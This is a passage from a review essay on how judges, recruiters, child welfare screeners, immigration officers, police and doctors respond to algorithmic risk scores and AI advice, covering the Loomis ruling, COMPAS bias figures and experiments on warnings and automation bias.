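The Dane County trial comes closest to testing whether judges accept bad advice they would otherwise have rejected. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases in which the tool recommended cash bail, and measured how often the judge rightly chose a signature bond instead. Seeing the recommendation made no clear difference to that rate. This is reasonable evidence against serious over-reliance by that judge with that tool, but the trial could have missed a small effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that the good studies cover only a few tools, almost all of them American.

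None of these court studies measured whether judges thought the scores were objective. The override rates do not establish this either, because a judge who sees a score as a neutral fact about risk may still give more weight to the defendant's age. The rates do show that if judges believed the scores were objective, that belief was not enough to make them follow the scores.

### Whether overrides corrected bias or added it

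Young defendants in Virginia are the clearest case of judges protecting a group from a risk tool. After the state introduced the tool, the chance that a defendant under 23 would go to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimated in their working paper that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Whether the judges corrected a bias depends on how bias is measured. Young people do reoffend more often, so their high scores were not errors, but following every recommendation would have placed a heavy burden on one age group.

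Virginia's judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than others with the same score, so their discretion added a disparity to the one already in the scores. Strict compliance with the scores would not necessarily have been fairer. In the simulations in Stevenson and Doleac's appendix, the effect of full compliance on Black defendants' relative chance of jail or prison ranged from an increase of 3.4 percentage points to a decrease of 2.3. The results depended on the sentences that the simulation assigned to people on each side of the cut-off, and most of the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

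In the large city, the effect of overriding the algorithm depended on the judge. Removing all judges' discretion would have prevented many bad decisions by the majority, but also the fairer and more accurate decisions made by a few. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant facts that the algorithm lacks, such as whether a defendant can afford bail, and limiting the discretion of those who don't improve.

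## Warnings about bias in court and in hiring

Warning people that a tool may be biased is easier than retraining judges or limiting their discretion. It also tests the critics' claim that judges and recruiters defer to a score because they think it is neutral. If the claim is right, they should defer less after a warning, especially when the score counts against the group that the warning mentions.

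### The Loomis case

The best-known warnings of this kind come from the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a ruling on the risk tool COMPAS. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the trial judge received a background report with COMPAS scores attached. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate pretrial risk, the risk of any new crime and the risk of a violent one, each from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three.

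The background report contained a warning against using the scores to decide whether to send someone to prison or how harsh a sentence should be. The prosecutor asked the judge to use them in sentencing anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

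Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret, so he could not learn how the formula had weighed his answers. He also objected that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his COMPAS report, including one that recorded 12 previous arrests, and could dispute the resulting scores. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that the court never addressed his inability to examine how much each answer counted. A defendant can confirm that he has 12 arrests without knowing whether they changed his score by one point or five.

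The court held that a tool that ignored the difference between men's and women's reoffending rates would misclassify both sexes. It did not regard the use of sex as discriminatory, because it made the scores more accurate. This is a reasonable point about prediction, and Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, where the argument would have been harder to win. But senior judges were treating accuracy as an answer to a complaint about unequal treatment, which can make a statistical disadvantage look neutral.

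The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores on condition that every background report containing them also carried these warnings:

1. Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores.
2. The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
3. Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
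4. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study checking it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
5. Northpointe developed COMPAS to help the corrections department with treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges with sentencing.

Judges also may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a separate opinion that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it.

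Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to explain the strengths and weaknesses of COMPAS on the record in each case. She also said the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and received few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to submit a brief. It therefore wrote its warnings without understanding the tool well, which may be why they mostly list open questions.

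### Whether the score made a difference to Loomis

The trial judge later said that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the risk scores, and the Supreme Court accepted that he had given them little or no weight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) finds the court's reasoning contradictory. The court praised risk tools for their potential to improve sentencing, which they can do only by influencing it, yet upheld this sentence because the tool had not influenced it. The paper concludes that appealing to judges' discretion eased the court's worries about risk tools without reducing the harm they do.

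The contradiction is less stark if a score changes only a few close cases, as the recommendation did in Dane County. The warnings would then have to work in those cases. A judge's own account is also weak evidence of how much a score influenced him. Participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiments often underestimated how much an AI had affected them, and this judge gave his account while defending his sentence.

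### The dispute behind the racial warning

The warning about minority offenders partly reflects an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, published in May 2016, seven weeks before the ruling. Its reporters compared COMPAS scores with later criminal records in Broward County, Florida. The Wisconsin Supreme Court quoted their finding that black defendants "were far more likely than white defendants to be incorrectly judged" as higher risk. The reporters also found that COMPAS wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than black defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and the court said it was in no position to evaluate either side's research.

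ProPublica's figures, with medium and high scores combined as "higher risk", show why both sides had a case:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New crime on record within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk label among people with no new crime | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk label among people with a new crime | 28% | 48% |
| New crime among people labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

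ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows and Northpointe the last one. Chouldechova's equation connects the two positions. Putting the base rate, the reliability of the label and the false negative rate into it gives the false positive rate for each group:

Black defendants: (0.51 / 0.49) × (0.37 / 0.63) × 0.72 ≈ 0.44
White defendants: (0.39 / 0.61) × (0.41 / 0.59) × 0.52 ≈ 0.23

Apart from rounding, these are the rates that ProPublica reported, so both sides' figures can be right at once.

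This makes the court's third warning hard to act on, because it gives a judge reason to worry about the tool in general but no way to find its mistakes. Suppose a judge reads the warning and then sees a high score for a Black defendant. She knows that the tool too often gives such labels to Black people who will not reoffend. But 63% of Black defendants with a higher-risk label did reoffend, a slightly higher rate than among white defendants with the same label, and she cannot tell from the report whether this man is among the other 37%. If she ignores the score, she may correct an injustice or discard a useful prediction.

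### Testing the court's warnings

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. The participants judged 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. They estimated the risk, said how confident they were, and decided whether to grant bail, with a machine prediction to help them.

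According to Max Planck Law, a network of legal research institutes, the warnings changed people's risk estimates and confidence but not their bail decisions. They also didn't make participants better at identifying which defendants went on to reoffend. The results were essentially the same when the researchers put the warnings into plain language and added that the machine's predictions were not very accurate, so legal jargon was probably not the main problem.

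A warning can change a participant's belief without changing her yes-or-no decision. For example, she might refuse bail whenever she thinks the chance of a new crime is above 50%. If the warning lowers her estimate for one defendant from 70% to 62%, she still refuses him bail. Only defendants she had placed slightly above 50% would benefit.

Another possible explanation is that people stuck to their first answer, since in most versions of the experiment they decided once before seeing the machine's prediction. But the warnings also had no effect on bail decisions when the researchers removed this first decision, or when they included more defendants who had committed violent crimes.

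To make the warnings harder to ignore, Engel and Grgić-Hlača then told participants how each case had turned out and rewarded them for correct answers. This had a small effect of borderline statistical significance. When the researchers also added strong graphical warnings, participants became clearly less likely to follow the advice, but they rejected it more often when it was closer to the truth. Such measures can therefore make people defer less, but they may lead people to reject the wrong advice, so counting overrides alone can make a programme look more successful than it is.

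The machine may have had little influence even before the warning, which would leave little deference for the warning to reduce. In an earlier bail experiment, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi found that machine advice had only a small effect on lay people (*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*). The participants were also not judges, who have more experience weighing doubtful evidence but may have less patience with a standard paragraph they have read many times.

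### Recruiters and bankers with a fair or a biased AI

A larger trial tested a more specific warning on professionals. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies on human oversight to limit the risks of such AI systems, and the researchers tested whether that oversight prevents discrimination.

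First, 528 members of the public acted as the applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a game in which a lender gave them 100 units of money, the sum tripled, and they decided how much to return. The researchers trained AI models on the results to predict who would do well at each task.

The professionals then made 12 choices between two applicants, using each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Those in personnel earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and those in banking earned the amount the borrower had returned.

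The researchers randomly assigned participants to work without AI, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that used both. People with the generic AI read that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, while people with the fair AI read that relying on it would ensure they did not. Each recommendation came with a grade for every characteristic. In one example, the generic AI gave an applicant two plus signs for being male and his rival two minus signs for being female. Explanations shown to doctors are also meant to show how a system reached its answer, but they seldom reveal a bias so plainly.

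Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. They were not very likely to follow either one. When the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time.

Someone tossing a coin would agree with the AI 50% of the time. To see how little 55% is, imagine that professionals copied the AI in some share of cases, c, and tossed a coin in the rest:

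c + (1 − c) / 2 = 0.55, so c = 0.10

In this simplified picture, people would have copied the AI in one case out of ten. Even that could overstate the AI's influence, since both might have favoured the same applicant for the same reasons, such as a better education. The equal response to the two systems is therefore good evidence that people were insensitive to a bias they knew about, but poor evidence that they deferred strongly to machines.

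The European Commission has summarised this finding in two different ways. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) concludes that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", whereas the Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that they were equally likely to follow both systems. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who read only the later one could easily think that recruiters accepted whatever the computer recommended.

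### How the bias still reached the decisions

Comparison with the group without AI shows that even this weak influence mattered. Bias here means how much an applicant's chance of selection differed by gender or nationality, after accounting for the applicant's other characteristics.

| | No AI (460 people) | Fair AI (474 people) | Generic AI (477 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Favoured women | No clear preference | Favoured men |
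| Nationality | Favoured Germans | Bias not reduced | Favoured Germans |

Professionals working without AI leaned towards women. The generic AI strongly favoured men, and professionals who used it leaned towards men too. Their agreement with the AI can't be just a coincidence, because their colleagues without it leaned the other way. The AI also shifted their choices by more than the final gap between men and women suggests, because it offset the preference for women seen without it.

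The fair AI removed the preference for women but left the preference for Germans. The overall preference for Germans also hid a difference between the two countries. When the researchers asked beforehand, both German and Italian professionals tended to say they favoured applicants from their own country. An AI that ignores nationality can't stop users from considering it when they can see it on the screen.

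Gaudeul and colleagues report that people followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. Matching preferences produce more agreement even if the advice affects everyone equally, so this result alone doesn't show selective adherence. For example, a manager who already prefers men would often choose the man the AI recommends even without seeing the recommendation.

A better test is whether personal preferences affected choices more when people had AI, and they did not. Professionals who said they preferred men chose more men than those who said they preferred women, by about the same amount in all three groups. The AI's bias seems to have added to people's own preferences without strengthening them. This also counts against the worry that prejudiced users could treat a fair AI's grade as a neutral starting point and then discriminate more precisely.

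The experiment cannot show how much the warning changed people's behavior, because everyone who used the generic AI received it. Without the warning, they might have followed the AI in 65% of cases instead of 55%, which would mean the warning had a substantial effect. The trial compared a biased system plus a warning with a fair system plus a reassurance. It shows that the warning did not make people more suspicious of the biased system than of the fair one, and did not keep the bias out of their decisions.

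Financial incentives may have weakened the warning's effect. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either AI completely than by making their own choices. The generic AI was also somewhat more accurate on the applicants' data, with 91% correct predictions in the hiring task against 85% for the fair one, so a recruiter who cared only about her bonus should have preferred the biased system. However, participants complained in later interviews that they received no feedback on their own or the AI's performance, so they had little chance to notice the difference.

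### Biased recommendations among equally qualified candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found a much stronger effect in a résumé-screening experiment. Their 528 participants chose candidates for 16 occupations, using recommendations from a simulated AI whose racial preferences were similar to or stronger than those of real language models. The résumés were of similar quality, and names and memberships indicated whether a candidate was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

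Participants selected the racial groups at equal rates when they had no AI or when the AI had no racial preference. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some people followed biased recommendations even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant, just as investors followed AI despite saying they preferred human advisers.

The gap between 55% and 90% is probably due largely to the choices people faced. Applicants in the European trial differed in education, income and interview performance, which gave professionals other grounds for deciding. When candidates are equally good, people can use a recommendation to break the tie without rejecting anyone who is obviously better. Real shortlists often contain several suitable people, so the bias may have most of its effect when an employer has no strong preference between candidates.

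Drawing attention to people's own biases seemed to help a little. Before screening résumés, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect a group, such as a race, with an idea, such as high status. Taking the test first made them 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status. The test contains no warning about AI, so its effect suggests that part of the problem was users' own readiness to accept a familiar stereotype.

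### Telling people about errors and responsibility

Warnings have worked better when the goal was to make people check. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked participants to select job applicants using an AI dashboard that was sometimes wrong. Some read general information about the system, some read that it could make errors, and others read that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers also varied how much the dashboard condensed the applicants' data, since a single overall score hides more than separate scores for skills and personality.

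People who knew about possible errors checked the applicants' information more thoroughly and thought more highly of their own decisions. Those who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. This is only a correlation, though, and conscientious people may both check more and choose better for other reasons. People's high opinion of their own decisions is also weak evidence that they decided well.

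Reminding people of their responsibility did not increase checking, which surprised the researchers because responsibility had reduced automation bias in an earlier flight simulation. Perhaps people who choose applicants already assume the decision is theirs, so the reminder adds nothing. The result casts doubt on rules that emphasise a human's final responsibility, as the Wisconsin court did when it left the weight of the score to each judge.

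The warning concerned errors in general, not bias against a group. A reviewer can find an ordinary error, such as a high rank for an applicant without the required degree, by comparing the recommendation with the applicant's file. But checking files one at a time won't reveal a bias if each rating looks defensible and the pattern appears only across hundreds of applicants.

Practice may be more effective than written information. Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments in which operators who experienced a system's failures during training relied on it less afterwards. This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people lose faith in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Overseers of a biased tool could similarly review past cases in which it wrongly rejected women, with the outcomes, before starting work. Engel and Grgić-Hlača's results are a reason for caution, because people can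 also learn to distrust a tool without learning when it is wrong.

### Belief in neutrality or indifference to bias

It is hard to believe that the warnings failed simply because people still thought the tool was neutral. The European professionals had read about the bias and could see the grades for gender on the screen. Engel and Grgić-Hlača's participants also took in what they read, since their risk estimates and confidence changed. People in both experiments had reason to doubt the tool, but their decisions did not reflect that doubt.

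A recruiter could accept such a warning and still believe the system was objective. The generic AI's grades came from real results, so the recruiter might agree that it treated men and women differently but regard the difference as a fact about performance. The Wisconsin court reasoned similarly about sex and reoffending. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti's experiments support this possibility, since women reacted less badly to an algorithm's bias when told that it followed a statistical rule based on past facts. If recruiters thought this way, some would have taken a warning that the system "uses gender" as a description of how it achieved its accuracy.

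Interviews held after the European trial offer a simpler explanation. The thirteen professionals who took part saw their role as representing their employer. They put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Such people can recognise discrimination and still go along with it. Thirteen volunteers are not a representative sample of 1,411 people, but their answers fit the finding that people warned about discrimination relied on the biased AI no less than on the fair one.

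They also asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. A judge with a COMPAS score has a better excuse for not knowing what to do than a recruiter in the trial. The judge knows only that the formula may overstate some people's risk, whereas the recruiter could see how much the AI had added for being male and could have disregarded it. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend clear rules for overrides, regular checks of final decisions for bias, and training backed by the organisation's own standards of fairness. An employer that wanted its recruiters to act on a warning would also have to remove the financial incentive to ignore it.

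## Child welfare screeners, immigration officers and police

The recruiters in the European trial saw little more than a short profile of each applicant and the AI's grades. Staff in public agencies usually know more about a case than its score reflects, because they have taken a phone call, read a file or met the person. But they differ greatly in how often they override their tools. Child welfare workers in one Pennsylvania county rejected about a third of their tool's strongest recommendations, while US immigration officers rarely released anyone after their tool stopped recommending release.

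### How the Allegheny score works

People in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, phone a hotline to report that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. The law requires an investigation of some reports, such as those of sexual abuse, and staff decide which of the others to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving these staff a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

The first version combined two statistical models, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). Looking two years ahead, one estimated the chance that someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate, and the other estimated the chance that the child would go into foster care if it did. Both used county records on matters such as past child welfare cases, crime, public benefits and public mental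 health care. Each estimate became a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the family's highest score. If one child scored 4 and 15 on the two models and his sister scored 10 and 3, staff saw 15.

Scores of 15 and above counted as high risk. If any child's foster care score reached 18, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", but a supervisor could override the label by documenting a reason. Staff gathered the facts and formed a recommendation before they ran the tool, so they could compare the score with their own view.

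### When the scores were wrong

For about the first year and a half, a software fault gave some families the wrong score. The tool's database queries returned zeros for events that were on record, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with staff decisions on about 11,800 reports.

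The tool influenced which families the staff investigated. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the families whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, up from 58% of similar families before. The overall investigation rate stayed around 45%.

If staff had relied on the number alone, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score equally often. They did not. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those who should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of all families with the mandatory label, and 57% of those who had received it by mistake. (Cheng and colleagues, who counted children and used different data, found that supervisors overrode the label for 21%.)

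A rate of 57% is still high for families whom the tool had labelled wrongly. The same three researchers looked more closely at this in a longer paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They compared families with the same correct score, while allowing for the type of allegation, the time of year and the worker who took the call. In their model, a mistaken mandatory label roughly doubled the odds of an investigation:

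exp(0.721) ≈ 2.1

For a family with a 50% chance of being investigated, that would raise the chance to about 67%. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% range from no effect to more than four times the odds. But investigations that followed a mistaken label led less often to services or a reopened case, which suggests that some were unnecessary. Fogliato and colleagues call this a slight tendency towards automation bias. They found no such tendency when the score was too low.

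The fault did not affect families at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed in other ways that staff noticed. This kind of error was also relatively easy to catch, because the facts missing from the score were still in the county's records and staff who had done the job before the county adopted the tool knew how to read them. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers trained with the score would do as well. A bias against one group is harder to spot, because every fact behind the score can be correct.

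### The racial gap

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had let the score decide. They measured bias as the difference between the shares of Black and white children whom the county investigated. The county later sent them better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, reran the figures:

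| Who or what decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone, investigating all high-risk cases | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Score alone, investigating only "mandatory" cases | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The gap was less than half as large when staff decided as it would have been under a rule of investigating every high-risk case. That rule would also have led to more investigations overall, which can itself widen a gap. But the last row shows that even a much stricter rule would have produced a wider gap than the staff did.

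Compared with the staff's own earlier decisions, however, little changed:

bias passed on = 7.1 − 7.8 = −0.7 points

The workers therefore reduced the racial disparity only in comparison with a policy of following the score automatically, which the county never adopted. They kept most of the score's disparity out of their decisions, but the gap that existed before the tool remained. Fogliato and colleagues likewise found that introducing the tool neither widened nor narrowed racial disparities.

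A gap in investigation rates does not show which decisions were right, since one group of children may be in greater danger or need more help. The accuracy figures are also inconclusive. In the original analysis, the score alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the staff, but with the corrected data the staff were 2 points more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. The decision to investigate also affects whether a child enters foster care, since that can hardly happen if nobody visits the home.

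In 2021 the researchers observed and interviewed 13 of the county's staff. Workers said the score gave too little weight to the current allegation. They also thought it was too high for families who used public services, because those families leave more traces in county records than families with private insurance. One caseworker wanted to close a case with the maximum score of 20 because the child was already in custody and a home visit would achieve nothing. Black families in the county tend to have more official records, so ignoring scores that seemed inflated by those records would narrow the racial gap, even if nobody intended it.

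Some workers did intend it. Five caseworkers said they took biased reporting of Black families into account, and one called the tool "very biased, but so is the world". These workers doubted the score's neutrality without needing a warning. Their accounts may make their decisions sound more deliberate than they were, though, because they were explaining choices made at least three years earlier and the interviewers had shown them the racial figures.

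### A score that helped although staff did not follow it

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar score in a large Colorado county. The score estimated a child's chance of entering foster care within two years, mostly from the family's past contact with the agency, and left out race and the current allegation. Teams of about five workers decided which reports to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children and randomized whether the team could see the scores for each child's household.

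Teams investigated about 30% of reports overall. Seeing the score did not lead them to investigate more often, either in general or for high-scoring children. An analyst who looked only at agreement with the score would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

But hospital records showed that children fared better when the team had seen their scores. They had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries (p = 0.068), and an index of six signs of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The teams seem to have made better choices about which children to visit. When teams had scores, investigators found existing injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when teams had no scores.

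The teams' notes offer a possible explanation. When the score was available, workers wrote somewhat more often about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. The score summarised a history they would otherwise have had to piece together, which may have left them more attention for what was new. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any reminder of the family's history would have helped as much.

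The trial also suggests that a score can correct human bias. When teams did not see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with such scores. The rates were similar when teams saw it. The sample included only 170 Black children, however, and as few as 23 in some of the groups compared, so the true effect could be much smaller. But simulations also suggest that the workers' judgement protected Hispanic and low-income children from extra investigations that a purely automatic rule would have caused.

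Workers in another Colorado county were even less willing to change their minds. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, soon after the county introduced a risk score. Only some teams had access to the score, and those teams discussed each case before looking at it.

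Workers accepted scores that matched their own judgement, and the researchers never saw anyone question one. They found scores in the middle of the range useless. They usually explained away scores that contradicted their judgement, for example by saying that the tool gave too much weight to old events. A high score changed the decision in only two cases, both times towards investigation. In another discussion, workers worried that a supervisor might reverse their decision not to investigate "because of the score".

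### Selective adherence

The Douglas County teams accepted scores that confirmed their views and dismissed those that did not. This is the general pattern behind selective adherence, but it leads to discrimination only if people's prior views differ by group. A confirming score has no direct effect when the team has already decided. It matters more when staff are unsure and a score sways the decision for some families but not for others, which can create a gap between groups even if the scores are fair.

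*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested for this pattern in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that cast doubt on it. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it was labelled as an algorithm's. The second, with 904 people, found the same and also varied whether the advice fitted a stereotype about the person's group. Participants followed the advice more readily when it fitted the stereotype, and this effect was just as strong when the advice came from the human expert. These results suggest that stereotypes affect how people use advice, and that a machine's apparent objectivity adds little.

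The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They did not favour the algorithm either, but this time they showed no sign of selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran this experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had used an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants also differ from the general public in training and experience, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

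The Allegheny records do not show selective adherence either. After the county introduced the tool, investigations of families with scores high enough for a mandatory label rose for both Black and white children, and slightly more for white children. If screeners had followed high scores more often when they fit a stereotype linking Black families with neglect, the rise would have been larger for Black children.

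### Immigration detention

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains people it wants to deport, has used a risk tool since 2012. According to *The Human Factor*, a study of how ICE staff use the tool, the agency introduced it to "lend objectivity, efficiency and accuracy" to its decisions. The tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. In 2017 ICE changed it so that it never recommended release.

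Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the suddenness of this change to measure its effect. Releases fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. If officers had ignored the tool, releases would have stayed near 10%, and if they had released people only on its recommendation, releases would have stopped. Removing the tool's release recommendation therefore eliminated about half of the releases. Some of the remaining releases may have followed a referral to a supervisor, so releases against a recommendation to detain made up at most about 5% of all decisions.

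No change in the people ICE arrested prompted the new formula. Officers still followed its recommendations to detain almost as often as before, even though it presumably now recommended detaining some people whom the old version would have recommended releasing. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice.

This resembles Kentucky's bail reform, except that the recommendation shifted towards detention instead of leniency. The change was a policy decision, but it reached officers as the output of a risk assessment. Officers may still have understood that the agency wanted fewer releases and acted accordingly. The appearance of objectivity may have mattered more outside the agency, where people could mistake a harsher policy for a neutral finding about individuals. Hausman measured a general tilt towards detention, not a difference between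 groups of migrants, so his result does not show whether officers passed on a bias against any nationality.

### VioGén in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a domestic violence victim's attacker will assault her again. The estimate helps determine whether she receives police protection. Officers complete one form for the first assessment and another as the case develops. Around 60,000 cases were active at any one time, according to *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021).

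A victim may misunderstand a question or answer it at a bad moment, and a score that is too low can leave her without protection. Officers therefore had the power to raise the score. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) uses VioGén as an example of a high-risk system. It cites evidence that officers trusted the score in most cases despite warning signs, and calls this automation bias.

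The warning signs make this more worrying than a high agreement rate alone, since officers and the system might often agree anyway. But officers could raise a score, not lower it, so they may have left some scores unchanged that they thought were too high. A fair measure of over-reliance would count only the cases in which the score was too low and the officer had reason to know it.

The data behind such systems can also systematically mislead officers. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a study of possible police uses of AI, points out that records usually omit what the police did to help. If protection prevents a second assault, the case looks as though it was never dangerous. A model trained on these records could give low risk scores to similar victims, who need the same protection.

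### Why some agencies override more than others

Staff in Allegheny County could hear the allegation and look up facts that the tool had missed, which helps explain why they overrode it. But access to independent information is not enough to make people override a score. Spanish officers also had information that pointed to danger, and by the account above they mostly kept the score anyway.

Time pressure alone does not explain deference either. The Douglas County teams averaged only 12 minutes per report and still rejected scores they disagreed with. Discussing each case before seeing the score probably helped, because a worker who has argued for a decision in front of colleagues has a reason to defend it. Someone who sees the score first may never form a separate opinion.

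The consequences of disagreeing seem to matter more. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, managers encouraged workers to consult the score, but workers faced no penalty for ignoring it. Hausman notes that ICE officers lack the independence of judges, and their supervisors increasingly reversed their decisions to release people. An ICE officer who overrides the tool faces extra trouble and perhaps blame, with little chance that the decision will stand.

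Belief in the tool's neutrality has the least direct support. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* lists it as a risk that could lead police officers to rely too much on a score, not as something anyone had observed. The studies of ICE and VioGén did not measure how objective officers thought their tools were, so this belief could still have contributed there.

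The Allegheny fault allows a comparison within one agency, with the same staff and a tool whose reputation hadn't changed. Workers corrected for many wrong scores, and the only sign that they deferred too much came when the tool marked an investigation as mandatory and a supervisor had to approve any exception. The word "mandatory" may have made the risk seem more certain as well as making an override harder. But if workers had been relying on a general belief that the score was objective, they should also have trusted the scores that were wrongly low.

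## Clinicians given biased advice and biased readings

In experiments, clinicians make many more mistakes when an AI system gives them wrong answers, even though they can usually look at the scan or examine the patient themselves and have years of training in doing so. They should be even better able to catch errors than the child welfare screeners in Allegheny County, who corrected many wrong scores because they could compare them with records they knew how to read. Few of the experiments tested why clinicians made these mistakes.

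### Rating the advice lower but following it anyway

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested whether doctors treat advice differently when it seems to come from a machine, a question other researchers had studied in lay people. They showed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading X-rays. Human experts had produced all the suggestions, but the researchers told some doctors that they came from an AI system and others that they came from an experienced radiologist. Each doctor received six correct suggestions and two wrong ones, rated their quality and gave a final diagnosis for each X-ray.

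Radiologists rated the same advice about half a point lower when they thought an AI had produced it (p = 0.001). The other doctors showed a smaller difference that was not statistically significant. Attributing the advice to an AI did not significantly change either group's diagnoses, but wrong advice made their diagnoses much worse, whether or not they thought it came from an AI. Radiologists performed about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38% better. Some 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors misdiagnosed every case in which the advice was wrong.

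The radiologists had a low opinion of the AI but were still swayed by its bad advice, much as investors who said they preferred human advisers still followed the AI. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice acted as an anchor. The doctors saw it together with the X-ray, before they had formed their own view, and may then have looked for signs that confirmed it. An anchor works regardless of its source, which would explain why the label did not matter. However, nobody diagnosed the X-rays without advice, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors the doctors would have made anyway.

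These results count against the claim that doctors defer more to a machine than to a colleague. They provide less evidence about perceived objectivity, because the radiologists rated the quality of the advice, not its impartiality. Most later experiments with clinicians did not present any advice as coming from a human, and did not ask how impartial the AI seemed. These experiments can show that clinicians defer to AI, but not that they do so because it seems impartial.

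### Experience and missed cancers

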